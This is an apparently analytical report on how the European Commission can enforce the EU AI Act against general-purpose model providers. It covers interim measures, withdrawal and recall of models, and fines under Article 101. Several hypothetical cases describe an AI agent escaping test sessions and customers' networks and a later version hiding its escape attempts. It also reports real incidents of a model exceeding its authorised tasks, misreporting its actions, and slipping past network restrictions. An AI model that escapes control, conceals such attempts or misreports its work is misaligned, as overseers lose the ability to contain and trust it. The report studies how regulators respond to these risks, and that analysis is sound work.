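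The Commission could less clearly use the power to stop a model's first release. The wording suggests that it could, but the power requires an apparent infringement, and the duties in Chapter V apply to models on the market. The Commission could point to its guidelines, which expect a provider to assess systemic risk from the main training run onwards. The provider could reply that it had not breached any duty before release. The Commission's position is much stronger for a new version of a model already on the market.

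PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing, noted when the draft came out in March that the Commission could pull a model from the market before any formal finding. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a note on the same draft by the law firm CMS, describes this power but does not discuss its legal basis. No legal opinion seems to have addressed that question by early December 2026, so what follows is again this report's own analysis.

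The Commission wrote the procedural regulation itself, as an implementing act. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can set out in detail how a law applies, but it can't add to the law or change it. The power to order interim measures must therefore already be in the AI Act. The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) in particular as its legal basis.

Article 92(6) is of little help on interim measures. Under the European Commission's text, it allows rules on how evaluations work and how the Commission involves independent experts, but an interim measure is not an evaluation and doesn't depend on one.

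Article 101(6) comes closer, because it allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission could argue that holding a model back preserves the situation while it prepares such proceedings. But an order to stop selling a product is a heavy burden in its own right. It is hard to describe as an arrangement for deciding on a fine, and it is not a safeguard for the provider. The link to the proceedings is weaker still because Article 5(3) applies only before they open. The Commission did not explain its reasoning in the recitals, which do not mention interim measures.

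The best argument in the Commission's favour comes from *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures against companies, although the regulation then in force did not mention such measures. It reasoned that the Commission's express power to make companies end infringements might become useless if the Commission could not act before its final decision.

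The nearest equivalent for AI models is point (c) of Article 93. If the Commission can request a restriction whenever that is necessary and appropriate, it can surely request one for a few weeks in an emergency. On this reading, Article 5(3) only limits how the Commission uses an existing power, by also requiring urgency and an apparent infringement.

This defence has limits. It works for orders that keep a model off the market, but not for an urgent order to change a model's safeguards, because that would bypass the evaluation that Article 93 requires before mitigation. Since *Camera Care*, lawmakers have also tended to write such powers into the law, as they did in the EU's 2003 competition regulation and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. In the July amendments on AI systems, they put what the recitals call "essential elements" of the AI Office's powers in the regulation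 itself and left the Commission only matters such as time limits and access to files.

Article 5(3) therefore looks defensible as an urgent form of restriction under Article 93, but weak as a separate power. This affects fines, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. In an emergency, the Commission would be wise to base its decision on both Article 5(3) and Article 93, which would strengthen its legal basis and allow it to fine non-compliance.

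### The provider's rights and the courts

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which lawmakers wrote for companies dealing with national product safety authorities. RGPD's online guide *Article 94* summarizes them as the rights to learn about a procedure, present arguments and challenge the decision.

Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to contest it. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to put its case. It can skip this step if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. These rules matter most for interim measures, because Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing.

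A provider may have less time to argue against losing the EU market than against a fine. Article 18 guarantees ten working days, about two weeks, to respond to a proposed withdrawal, while a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, up from 14 in the March draft. The procedural regulation also gives a provider access to the Commission's file only after it has received preliminary findings on a fine, so a provider facing a withdrawal would have to invoke its general right to see its file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

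The main protection against an excessive measure is proportionality, which binds the Commission in everything it does and which Article 93 repeats in the words "necessary and appropriate". A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, it must be the least burdensome one that would work, and its burden must not be out of proportion to its benefit. Article 93 does not say which steps must come first, but in practice proportionality supplies much of that order. The Commission is not legally required to evaluate a model before requesting its withdrawal, but without an evaluation it may struggle to show that a milder measure would have failed. Clear evidence from real incidents could make up for the missing evaluation.

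A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only uphold a withdrawal decision or annul it in whole or in part. They can't replace it with a restriction they think would have been enough.

The EU courts usually leave the Commission some room for judgement on complex technical questions, but they check that the facts are accurate, that the evidence is complete enough to support the conclusion, and that the reasoning is coherent. In a case about an AI model, the provider could ask how many sessions the testers ran, whether the setting was realistic and why they chose one threshold over another, and the Commission would need records to answer each question.

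Challenging the measure in court does not suspend it. The provider has to ask the court's president for a suspension and show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The courts do not normally regard lost revenue as irreparable, because money can make up for it later. A case can easily take more than a year, by which time the model may be obsolete. So a provider could win in court after being shut out of the EU market for the model's whole commercial life.

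### One case along each route

The hypothetical company from earlier says it has fixed the cause of its model's escape but has sent no test results. It sells the model across the EU as a chatbot and as an agent.

**Compliance steps.** The company's technical file ends before the escape, although Article 53 requires it to be up to date. The Commission requests that the company add the results of all later tests within four weeks. The company adds one sentence saying it ran none. The Commission now has written evidence of a poor assessment, but on the narrow reading of Article 93 it still can't request that the company run the missing tests.

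In a hypothetical case, the AI Office evaluates a model, and the agent tries to escape in 12 of 300 test sessions. The company disputes how realistic the setting was, but the testers recorded every attempt. As a mitigation, the Commission requests that the agent get a person's approval before it connects to any new outside system. The Commission could not have requested this if the agent had never tried to escape, even though the company hadn't checked its own fix.

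**Restriction.** Suppose instead that there has been no evaluation, and the agent breaks out of three customers' networks within two weeks. After hearing from the company, the Commission requests that it stop offering the agent in the EU, but the chatbot stays on sale. A request to withdraw the whole model would have been harder to defend, because the company could argue that switching off the agent was enough.

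**Commitments.** In a structured dialogue, the company offers to limit the agent's sessions to one hour, bring in outside testers every three months and send the Office their full reports. The Commission makes the offer binding and closes the matter without deciding whether the company broke the law. Six months later, the testers report that a new version has learned to hide its attempts to escape. Because this significantly changes the risk, the Commission can reopen the case.

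**Interim measures.** Suppose that on a Friday an employee uses the whistleblower tool to send the Office internal messages about an upgrade due out on Monday. The messages show that engineers saw the new version escape dozens of times and that a manager cancelled the risk assessment. The Commission orders the company to hold the upgrade back from the EU and hears the company's side the following week. The company obeys but sues. If the Commission based its order on both Article 5(3) and Article 93, the court will mostly have to decide whether the order was proportionate. If it relied on Article 5(3) alone, the company could win without the court considering whether the upgrade was dangerous.

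## What would restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model involve?

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the AI Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. In the European Commission's text, Article 3(16) defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has been made available to deployers, the people or organisations that use it in their work. Article 3(17) defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The July 2026 amendments added new definitions to Article 3, but these two definitions still cover only systems in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

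The definitions suit a product like a toaster. Taking toasters off shop shelves is a withdrawal, and having owners return them is a recall. For a model, a withdrawal would stop the provider from supplying it to anyone new, and a recall would also reach people who already have it.

The distinction between withdrawal and recall works for a model that customers download. It works less well for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because customers never receive a copy and every answer is arguably a new act of supply. Cutting off existing customers could then count as either a withdrawal or a recall. The Commission can avoid this argument by specifying what the provider must switch off, for whom and by when.

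The Act does not define "restrict" either. In Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a copy of the article with the Act's definitions inserted, the word applies to making a model available on the market, a term the Act does define for models. A restriction would therefore limit who can get the model in the EU, or in what form.

What each measure requires depends on how the provider supplies the model. The table assumes that the definitions for systems carry over.

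| Supply | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own website, app or interface | Switch off a function, or serve only some customers | Accept no new EU customers | Cut off existing EU customers too | Text and code the model has already produced; access through servers outside the EU |
| Cloud company | The same limits, applied by the cloud company | Remove the model from the cloud company's EU catalogue | Also shut down copies that customers are using | The same, plus any copy the cloud company keeps |
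| Downloadable weights | Offer the files only to approved users | Take the files down | Also ask people and platforms to delete their copies | Every copy that someone keeps |

### Models on the provider's own servers

A provider that runs a model itself can cut off customers on its own, usually within hours. The best European evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against two chatbots.

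On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president issued an urgent order over ChatGPT that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, effective as soon as the company received it. The grounds included false information about people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13 (Garante, 2024). OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

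The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine steps for OpenAI and required it to complete seven of them by 30 April, after which Garante would suspend the block. The seven included explaining publicly how OpenAI used personal data in training, letting people object to that use even if they had never used ChatGPT, and asking users in Italy for their age. The other two steps, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, could wait until after the service returned.

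ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that ChatGPT came back on 28 April, so the block lasted about four weeks. Some of the changes went beyond Italy, including a form that let all European users keep their chats out of OpenAI's training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

The block did not stop everyone. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides where its users are, suggested that the use of tools for getting round blocks rose significantly. The study does not show how many people used these tools to reach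 ChatGPT, but it suggests that people who want to evade a national block can do so easily.

The two developers of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, were less cooperative. When the Garante sent them questions on 28 January 2025, they replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the first two claims and ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The Garante's press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called their reply completely insufficient.

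On the day of the order, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. In the AI Act's terms, the companies had carried out something like a withdrawal but not a recall. The Garante set no end date for the order, and it reserved the right to take further steps after its investigation. The Garante could threaten criminal penalties and fines, but the companies had no representative in the EU, which was one of the violations it found.

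In both orders, the Garante limited the processing of personal data under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which did not require it to judge whether the underlying models were dangerous. The orders are useful evidence of how a block works in practice, but weak evidence of how a court would treat a withdrawal on safety grounds.

A measure under Article 93 would cover all 27 EU countries, so users could not get round it by connecting through another member state. They could still connect through Switzerland or the United States. The Commission could hardly expect the provider to catch every such user, but it could expect the provider to close accounts with EU billing addresses.

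### Models on someone else's cloud

Many businesses get models from a cloud company and have no direct contract with the developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, its own service for using AI models, and through the Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026).

The Commission can send an Article 93 request only to the model's provider. A cloud company that merely hosts the model is not the provider, so the provider has to get the cloud company to act. The contract between them therefore needs to let the provider demand a shutdown at any hour, including the removal of copies customers are already using.

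A US case from June 2026 shows that restricting access to a model can work quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved customers. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, late evening in Brussels, Anthropic received a letter containing an export control order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

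The order allowed access for US citizens, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. When the Commission drafts a restriction, it should consider whether the provider can check who or what is covered, because a provider that can't may have to shut the whole model down. Providers can check a customer's billing address or which version a customer uses much more easily than who is typing.

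The cloud services lost the model at about the same time, according to the online newsletter The State of AI (*The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's own platforms offered Fable 5 again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

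Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the model's safeguards did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and said that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. The company had an interest in saying so, but the objection would come up in Europe too. All current safeguards have weaknesses, so the Commission would need to show why one weakness was serious enough to take a model away from everyone.

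### Businesses that build on the model

A withdrawal also affects companies that did nothing wrong. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) told customers that it had suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its Copilot coding assistant, three days after adding the model. It said other Claude models were still available.

That was a mild case, because the model was three days old and most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. A company that has relied on a model for a year is in a harder position. Suppose a firm sells software that drafts replies to insurance claims. It has adjusted its instructions to one model over many months and paid the provider to fine-tune a version on past claims. If the provider has to shut the model down, the firm loses the fine-tuned version too. It can switch to another model the same day, but it can't know without testing whether the new model misreads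 medical reports that the old one handled well.

Switching automatically to another model can hide this problem. The State of AI reported that when Fable 5 went offline, sessions in progress failed and new requests "quietly" went to a weaker model. If that happened to the insurance firm, it might send out worse letters for days before anyone noticed. When Anthropic later decided to send some blocked Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, it said it would tell users each time, which seems like the minimum a provider should do.

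Article 93 gives these businesses no right to notice, a transition period or a say in the decision. Their contracts may not protect them much either. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) observes that most agreements with AI providers contain broad clauses that allow suspension for regulatory compliance. The law firm advises companies to prepare alternatives and to plan for losing a model within 48 hours. A business could ask the EU courts to annul the measure, but it would normally have to show that the measure concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult for one customer among thousands.

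The Commission can soften the effects by setting different deadlines for different customers. It could stop sales to new customers at once and give existing business customers a month to switch. It could also let them keep using the model for tasks unrelated to the risk. A month's notice makes sense if the problem is, say, an unreliable risk assessment, but much less if criminals are using the model to hack into hospitals, because they could keep using it for that month too.

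### Taking away only part of a model

The Commission could often deal with a risk without removing the whole model, for example by removing a capability. To get the export controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks certain requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique that had worried the government in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. After the model returned, users complained of restrictions on coding and basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

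A classifier leaves the capability in the model and only makes it harder to reach. Removing the capability would require more training, and testers could never be sure it was gone. This retraining might also count as mitigation, which requires an evaluation first.

Another option is to limit the model to vetted users. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The Commission could similarly let hospitals or security teams keep using a model that it wanted off the open market. The provider would have to check who its customers are, which is feasible for a few hundred organisations but much harder for millions of consumers.

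The Commission could also block a single version, if it is clear what counts as one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a measure against "Fable 5" would leave Mythos 5 on sale, while a measure against the underlying model would remove both. A provider could retrain a blocked version slightly and release it under a new name. A careful measure would cover versions derived from the blocked one, but let the provider show that a new version had fixed the problem.

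Providers already hold back individual model versions voluntarily. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and had not always reported accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI will keep refining the underlying model, which could be used in later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

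The decision shows that a leading company can give up a planned release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about withdrawal, since no customer had the model and no business had built anything on it.

In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If a company needs that long to stop a run on its own computers, the Commission could not reasonably expect a provider and several cloud companies to act within minutes.

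### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a provider has published a model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off. The weights are a set of files, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own or rented computers without contacting the provider. People also fine-tune the model, compress it to run on cheaper machines, and upload the results under new names.

The provider can still take the files off its own pages within minutes. It can also warn users, stop offering updates, and ask Hugging Face and similar platforms to delete copies. But it may not know who downloaded the model, and it often has no legal right to make them delete it. Some common open licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable. The Commission can't use Article 93 to order deletion by people who only keep a copy or by platforms that host one, because they are not providers.

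A recall is still legally possible. Article 3 defines a recall of an AI system by what a measure *aims* to achieve. If that definition carries over to models, a provider could comply by doing everything it can, even if thousands of copies remained. The Commission would do better to list the steps it expects than to request a "recall" and leave the provider to guess how much effort is enough.

The DeepSeek case shows a practical limit of such orders when a model is openly available. According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, anyone can freely use and modify the company's model and code. The Italian authority's order covered the data processing behind DeepSeek's own service, so it did not stop people in Italy from running the model themselves. This matters less for data protection, because someone who runs the model on their own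 computer doesn't send their conversations to China. It would matter more if the model could help someone design a pathogen, because every copy would pose that danger.

A recall would still have some effect. The AI Office and national authorities can act against products built on the recalled model, and most companies would switch to another model because their customers and insurers would insist. The people most likely to keep using the old copies are those who wanted the dangerous capability, and any safeguards the provider adds later will not affect them.

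## How large are the fines, and how are they imposed?

If a provider refuses to answer the Commission's questions, admit testers or withdraw a model, the Commission's main means of pressure is a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine against any model provider.

### The four grounds

In the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has:

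- broken the "relevant provisions" of the Act;
- ignored a request for documents or information under Article 91, or given an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Article 101 doesn't list the "relevant provisions", but they must include the duties in Chapter V, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and assessing its risks. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that fines should help enforce the obligations on model providers, with no exception for the safety duties. The other three grounds concern cooperation, so the Commission could fine a provider for an incomplete answer even if its model is safe.

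Whatever the ground for the fine, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company meets this condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if it didn't know that it was breaking the law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court added that the company's management need not have known about the conduct. If the courts apply the same approach to the AI Act, a provider couldn't defend a misleading answer by arguing that its directors didn't know an engineer had left out a failed test.

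Negligence is harder to show when a provider did not notice a problem. If an agent escaped and nobody at the company noticed, the Commission would have to show that a careful provider would have. Experts may disagree about whether it would have, because the law requires "state of the art" evaluation without defining the term. A provider that had followed the Code of Practice on monitoring would have good evidence that it took care.

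### How high the ceiling is

The maximum fine on any of the four grounds is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any company with turnover below €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |
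| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Article 99 caps fines for small companies that break the rules on AI systems at the lower of the two limits. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up with almost no revenue could in theory face a €15 million fine for a missing copyright policy. The Commission would have to show that the fine was proportionate, which it almost certainly couldn't.

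Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. Three per cent of that is about $12 billion, or somewhat more than €10 billion. Christoph gives a more cautious figure of over €9 billion. Using Alphabet's revenue assumes that the whole corporate group counts, but Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", which doesn't settle the question. In competition and data protection law, the Court counts the group because those laws refer to an "undertaking", which can include a parent and its subsidiaries. For a model developed by a subsidiary with €100 million in revenue, in a group with €100 billion, the ceiling would be €15 million if only the subsidiary counts and €3 billion if the group does. The Commission could argue that the parent is itself a provider if it had the model developed and marketed it under its own name.

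It is also unclear which year is "the preceding financial year". In competition law, similar wording normally means the last full year before the decision. The choice matters for AI companies because their revenue can multiply within a year. Suppose a provider earns €5 billion in 2026 and €15 billion in 2027, breaks the rules in 2027, and is fined in 2028. The ceiling would be €150 million if the year before the breach counts, and €450 million if the year before the decision counts. On either reading, the Commission has to use a full year's turnover, not the "run rate" that AI companies often announce, which usually multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12.

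### Two figures that don't apply

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for refusing to cooperate, although some published accounts of the Act give one. Christoph, for example, writes that a provider that ignores an information request or denies access for an evaluation risks at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from Article 99, which deals with AI systems. Houthoff's *AI Act*, a briefing by a Dutch law firm, says the 1% tier is for companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some products.

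For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the mistake would put the maximum fine for refusing to answer the Commission at €200 million instead of €600 million. A lower maximum would also give a provider hiding a serious breach a reason to refuse. It could risk the €200 million fine and hope that the Commission never found the evidence for a €600 million one. Under the current law, the maximum fine is the same for the refusal and the breach.

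The other mistaken figure is 7%, which also comes from Article 99 and applies to prohibited uses of AI. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes it from the 3% ceiling for model providers. The 7% ceiling has applied since 2 December 2026, for example, to companies that offer AI systems for making fake nude images of real people without their consent, which risk a fine of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

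A model developer can still face the 7% ceiling for its finished products, because the AI Office's authority over systems that a company builds on its own model includes enforcing the prohibitions, as the European Commission confirmed when enforcement began. For example, the 7% ceiling would apply if the company's chatbot broke the ban on fake nudes, while failing to assess the systemic risks of the underlying model would carry a 3% ceiling.

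### What determines the amount

Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Publishing a training summary three weeks late should therefore lead to a much smaller fine than releasing a model without a risk assessment and selling it for a year.

Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation contains a formula for calculating fines. The Commission's guidelines for competition cases start from a share of the company's sales of the product concerned and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted. That method would suit AI models badly, because a company may offer its most dangerous model for free or to only a few customers, and sales would then be a poor measure of the harm the model could do.

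The Commission must also take into account any binding commitments the provider has made under Article 93 and any commitments in a code of practice. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says only that it "may" treat commitments "implemented in line with" an approved code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. The two texts are compatible if the Commission has to consider the commitments but doesn't have to reduce the fine. The word "implemented" also means that signing a code is not a mitigating factor by itself. If a signatory promised to use outside testers and then stopped using them, the Commission might even count the broken promise against the signatory, since Article 101 doesn't specify that commitments can only lower a fine.

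Credit for binding commitments will matter less often, because if the Commission accepts a provider's commitments, the provider normally avoids a fine in that case. It would matter if the Commission later reopened the case or fined the provider for something else.

Under the guidelines, the Commission will be somewhat lenient in the early years. It will give "particular consideration" to a company that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. It also plans to take into account that outside evaluators are still few and their methods may be inconsistent. This should help a newcomer that hired a weak evaluator in good faith much more than a company like OpenAI or Google.

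### When a provider keeps refusing

If a provider pays a fine for refusing to give the Commission access to its model and still refuses, the Commission probably can't impose a periodic penalty payment, which grows each day until the company complies. Many EU laws allow such payments. Article 101 mentions them in its rules on setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but its opening sentence, which grants the power to impose penalties, covers only fines. The procedural regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits, but it can't create a power that the Act lacks. The mention in Article 101 is probably left over from an earlier draft. EU courts require a clear legal basis for a penalty and would be unlikely to accept a passing mention as one.

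The Commission would therefore have to keep imposing separate fines. It could adopt a new decision demanding access by a new date, and start a second case if the provider missed that date. Article 101 doesn't limit the number of fines, but EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same conduct, so each fine would have to cover a new refusal and would require the whole procedure again.

The Commission's lack of power to impose daily penalties on model providers matters mainly because of timing. If it could charge them 5% of average daily turnover, as it can for AI systems, the total would take 219 days to reach the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover. A daily penalty would cost less than the maximum fine for the first seven months, but it would start growing soon after the deadline, and the provider could stop the increase by complying. A fine gives a provider that is already refusing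 less reason to comply this week rather than next month.

The Commission could also argue that, without access, it can't rule out a serious danger and has to restrict the model under Article 93. The provider may worry about that more than about a second fine, although the Commission would still need enough evidence that the restriction was necessary.

### From opening a case to a decision

Under its procedural regulation, the European Commission "may" open proceedings over any conduct that Article 101 covers. The regulation doesn't specify how much suspicion the Commission needs to do so. The Commission can request information, test a model or request measures without opening proceedings. Opening them shows that it is considering a fine, but doesn't mean that it has found an infringement.

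OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face formal proceedings. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both in December 2026, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

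**Preliminary findings.** The Commission's next step towards a fine is to send the provider preliminary findings. If it concludes there are no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes the case.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft, starting on the next working day. The reply can't exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, which leaves room for well over 30,000 words, and annexes that contain only evidence don't count. The time limit is likely to be more of a problem than the page limit. In the hypothetical case from earlier, the Commission's testers ran 300 sessions with the company's agent. If the company wanted to repeat those tests under more realistic conditions, it would have three weeks to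 do so unless the Commission agreed to an extension.

The Commission can ignore anything it receives late. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, whereas a company in a competition case can ask for one.

**Access to the file.** After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the evidence. The Commission gives it every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has engaged and named to the Commission can see the rest of the file without redactions. They can't show these documents to the provider. They have to tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation.

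These rules protect other companies whose documents are in the file, but they may make technical disputes harder to resolve. The engineers who trained an agent are usually the people best able to explain why it behaved oddly. If the Commission relied on the records of the 300 sessions in its findings, the engineers could study them, apart from any redacted parts. If the records were only in the rest of the file, an outside expert would have to work out what had happened without asking the engineers about the details.

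Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel stay closed to everyone. This could cause a dispute if the Commission appointed panel members to test a model, since the provider would want their working notes and the Commission might treat them as internal.

Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case agrees that the provider's side may get access to them, although the Commission must still protect business secrets and other confidential information. A company thinking of handing over its emails with a model provider should mark the confidential parts first, because the Commission may treat unmarked material as not confidential.

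The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to decide a case after opening it. If the Commission imposes a fine, it informs the AI Board, but Article 101 doesn't require it to publish the decision.

### Time limits

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, so a provider that has never published its training summary can't avoid one by waiting.

Like an invitation to a structured dialogue, a request for information, a request for access to the model or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, but the outer limit of ten years still applies. If a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 September 2026 and the Commission took none of these steps, it could fine the provider until September 2031. If it requested information about that answer in June 2030, it would have until June 2035. Another request in 2034 would give it only until September 2036,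 when the ten years end. Time spent in court doesn't count towards the limit.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and its attempts to collect restart that period. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce its fines through the national courts of the member states. Those courts can reach a provider's bank accounts and property in Europe, but not its money in California or Hangzhou. The provider's authorised representative in the EU doesn't owe the fine, because Article 101 applies only to providers.

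### What the courts can do

A provider can challenge a fine in the same EU courts as a withdrawal order. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, a power EU law calls unlimited jurisdiction. They can decide what fine is appropriate for the infringement even if the Commission made no legal error in its calculation.

If the Commission fines a provider €300 million for two years of inadequate risk assessment and the court finds evidence for only one year, the court can set a new fine without sending the case back to the Commission. It could also raise the fine, up to the ceiling, if it thought the Commission had given the provider too much credit for its commitments. In competition cases, the courts have often reduced fines and very rarely increased them, so a provider doesn't risk much by appealing.

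An appeal doesn't suspend the duty to pay. In competition cases, companies usually pay provisionally or give the Commission a bank guarantee until the judgment.

### Can the Commission fine conduct from before August 2026?

It is unsettled whether the Commission can now fine a provider for a breach that took place between August 2025, when the duties began to apply, and August 2026, when the Commission's powers did. The question concerns only those duties, because the Commission could not make formal requests or demand access until its powers under Articles 91 to 93 applied, as Simmons & Simmons explain.

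Article 113(b), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applies the chapter on penalties from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101". The copy of Article 101 on artificialintelligenceact.eu nevertheless cites that provision and gives 2 August 2025 as the article's starting date. Law firms generally agree that the exception postponed the fines. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the delay aligns the penalties with the Commission's other enforcement powers. The delay could mean either that the Commission had to wait before fining anyone, or that nothing done during the wait can lead to a fine.

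The Commission can reasonably argue that it may fine conduct from before August 2026 and only had to wait until then to do so. The duties were binding throughout the first year, and its guidelines stress that the lack of enforcement did not change this. Companies also had fair warning, because lawmakers published Article 101, including the maximum fine, in July 2024. The procedural regulation lets the Commission fine conduct up to five years old and makes no exception for conduct before August 2026.

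The provider's argument is stronger. Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody may receive a heavier penalty than the one that applied when they committed the offence, and the EU courts have applied this principle to competition fines. In May 2026 no penalty applied to a breach of Article 55, because lawmakers had expressly excluded Article 101 when they brought the rest of the chapter into force. The five-year limit doesn't help the Commission much, since the Commission can't extend the reach of the Act through its own regulation. Its guidelines also provide for fines from 2 August 2026 for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which suggests that a company that had corrected its breach by then would not be fined.

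There is also a practical argument for this reading. During the first year, the AI Office encouraged providers to disclose their difficulties. If it could now fine them for what they disclosed, they would be more guarded in future dialogues.

Whether the Commission can fine conduct from before August 2026 may matter less than it seems, because many breaches continue past that date. Suppose a provider should have published a training summary in August 2025 but does so in February 2027. The Commission can clearly fine it, but should count only the six months after August 2026 towards the duration, not the full 18. If a company learned of a break-in in May 2026 and reported it far too late, in July, the Commission probably can't fine it for the delay, because the breach had already ended by August. If the company reported it in September, part of the delay would fall within the period the Commission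 can punish.

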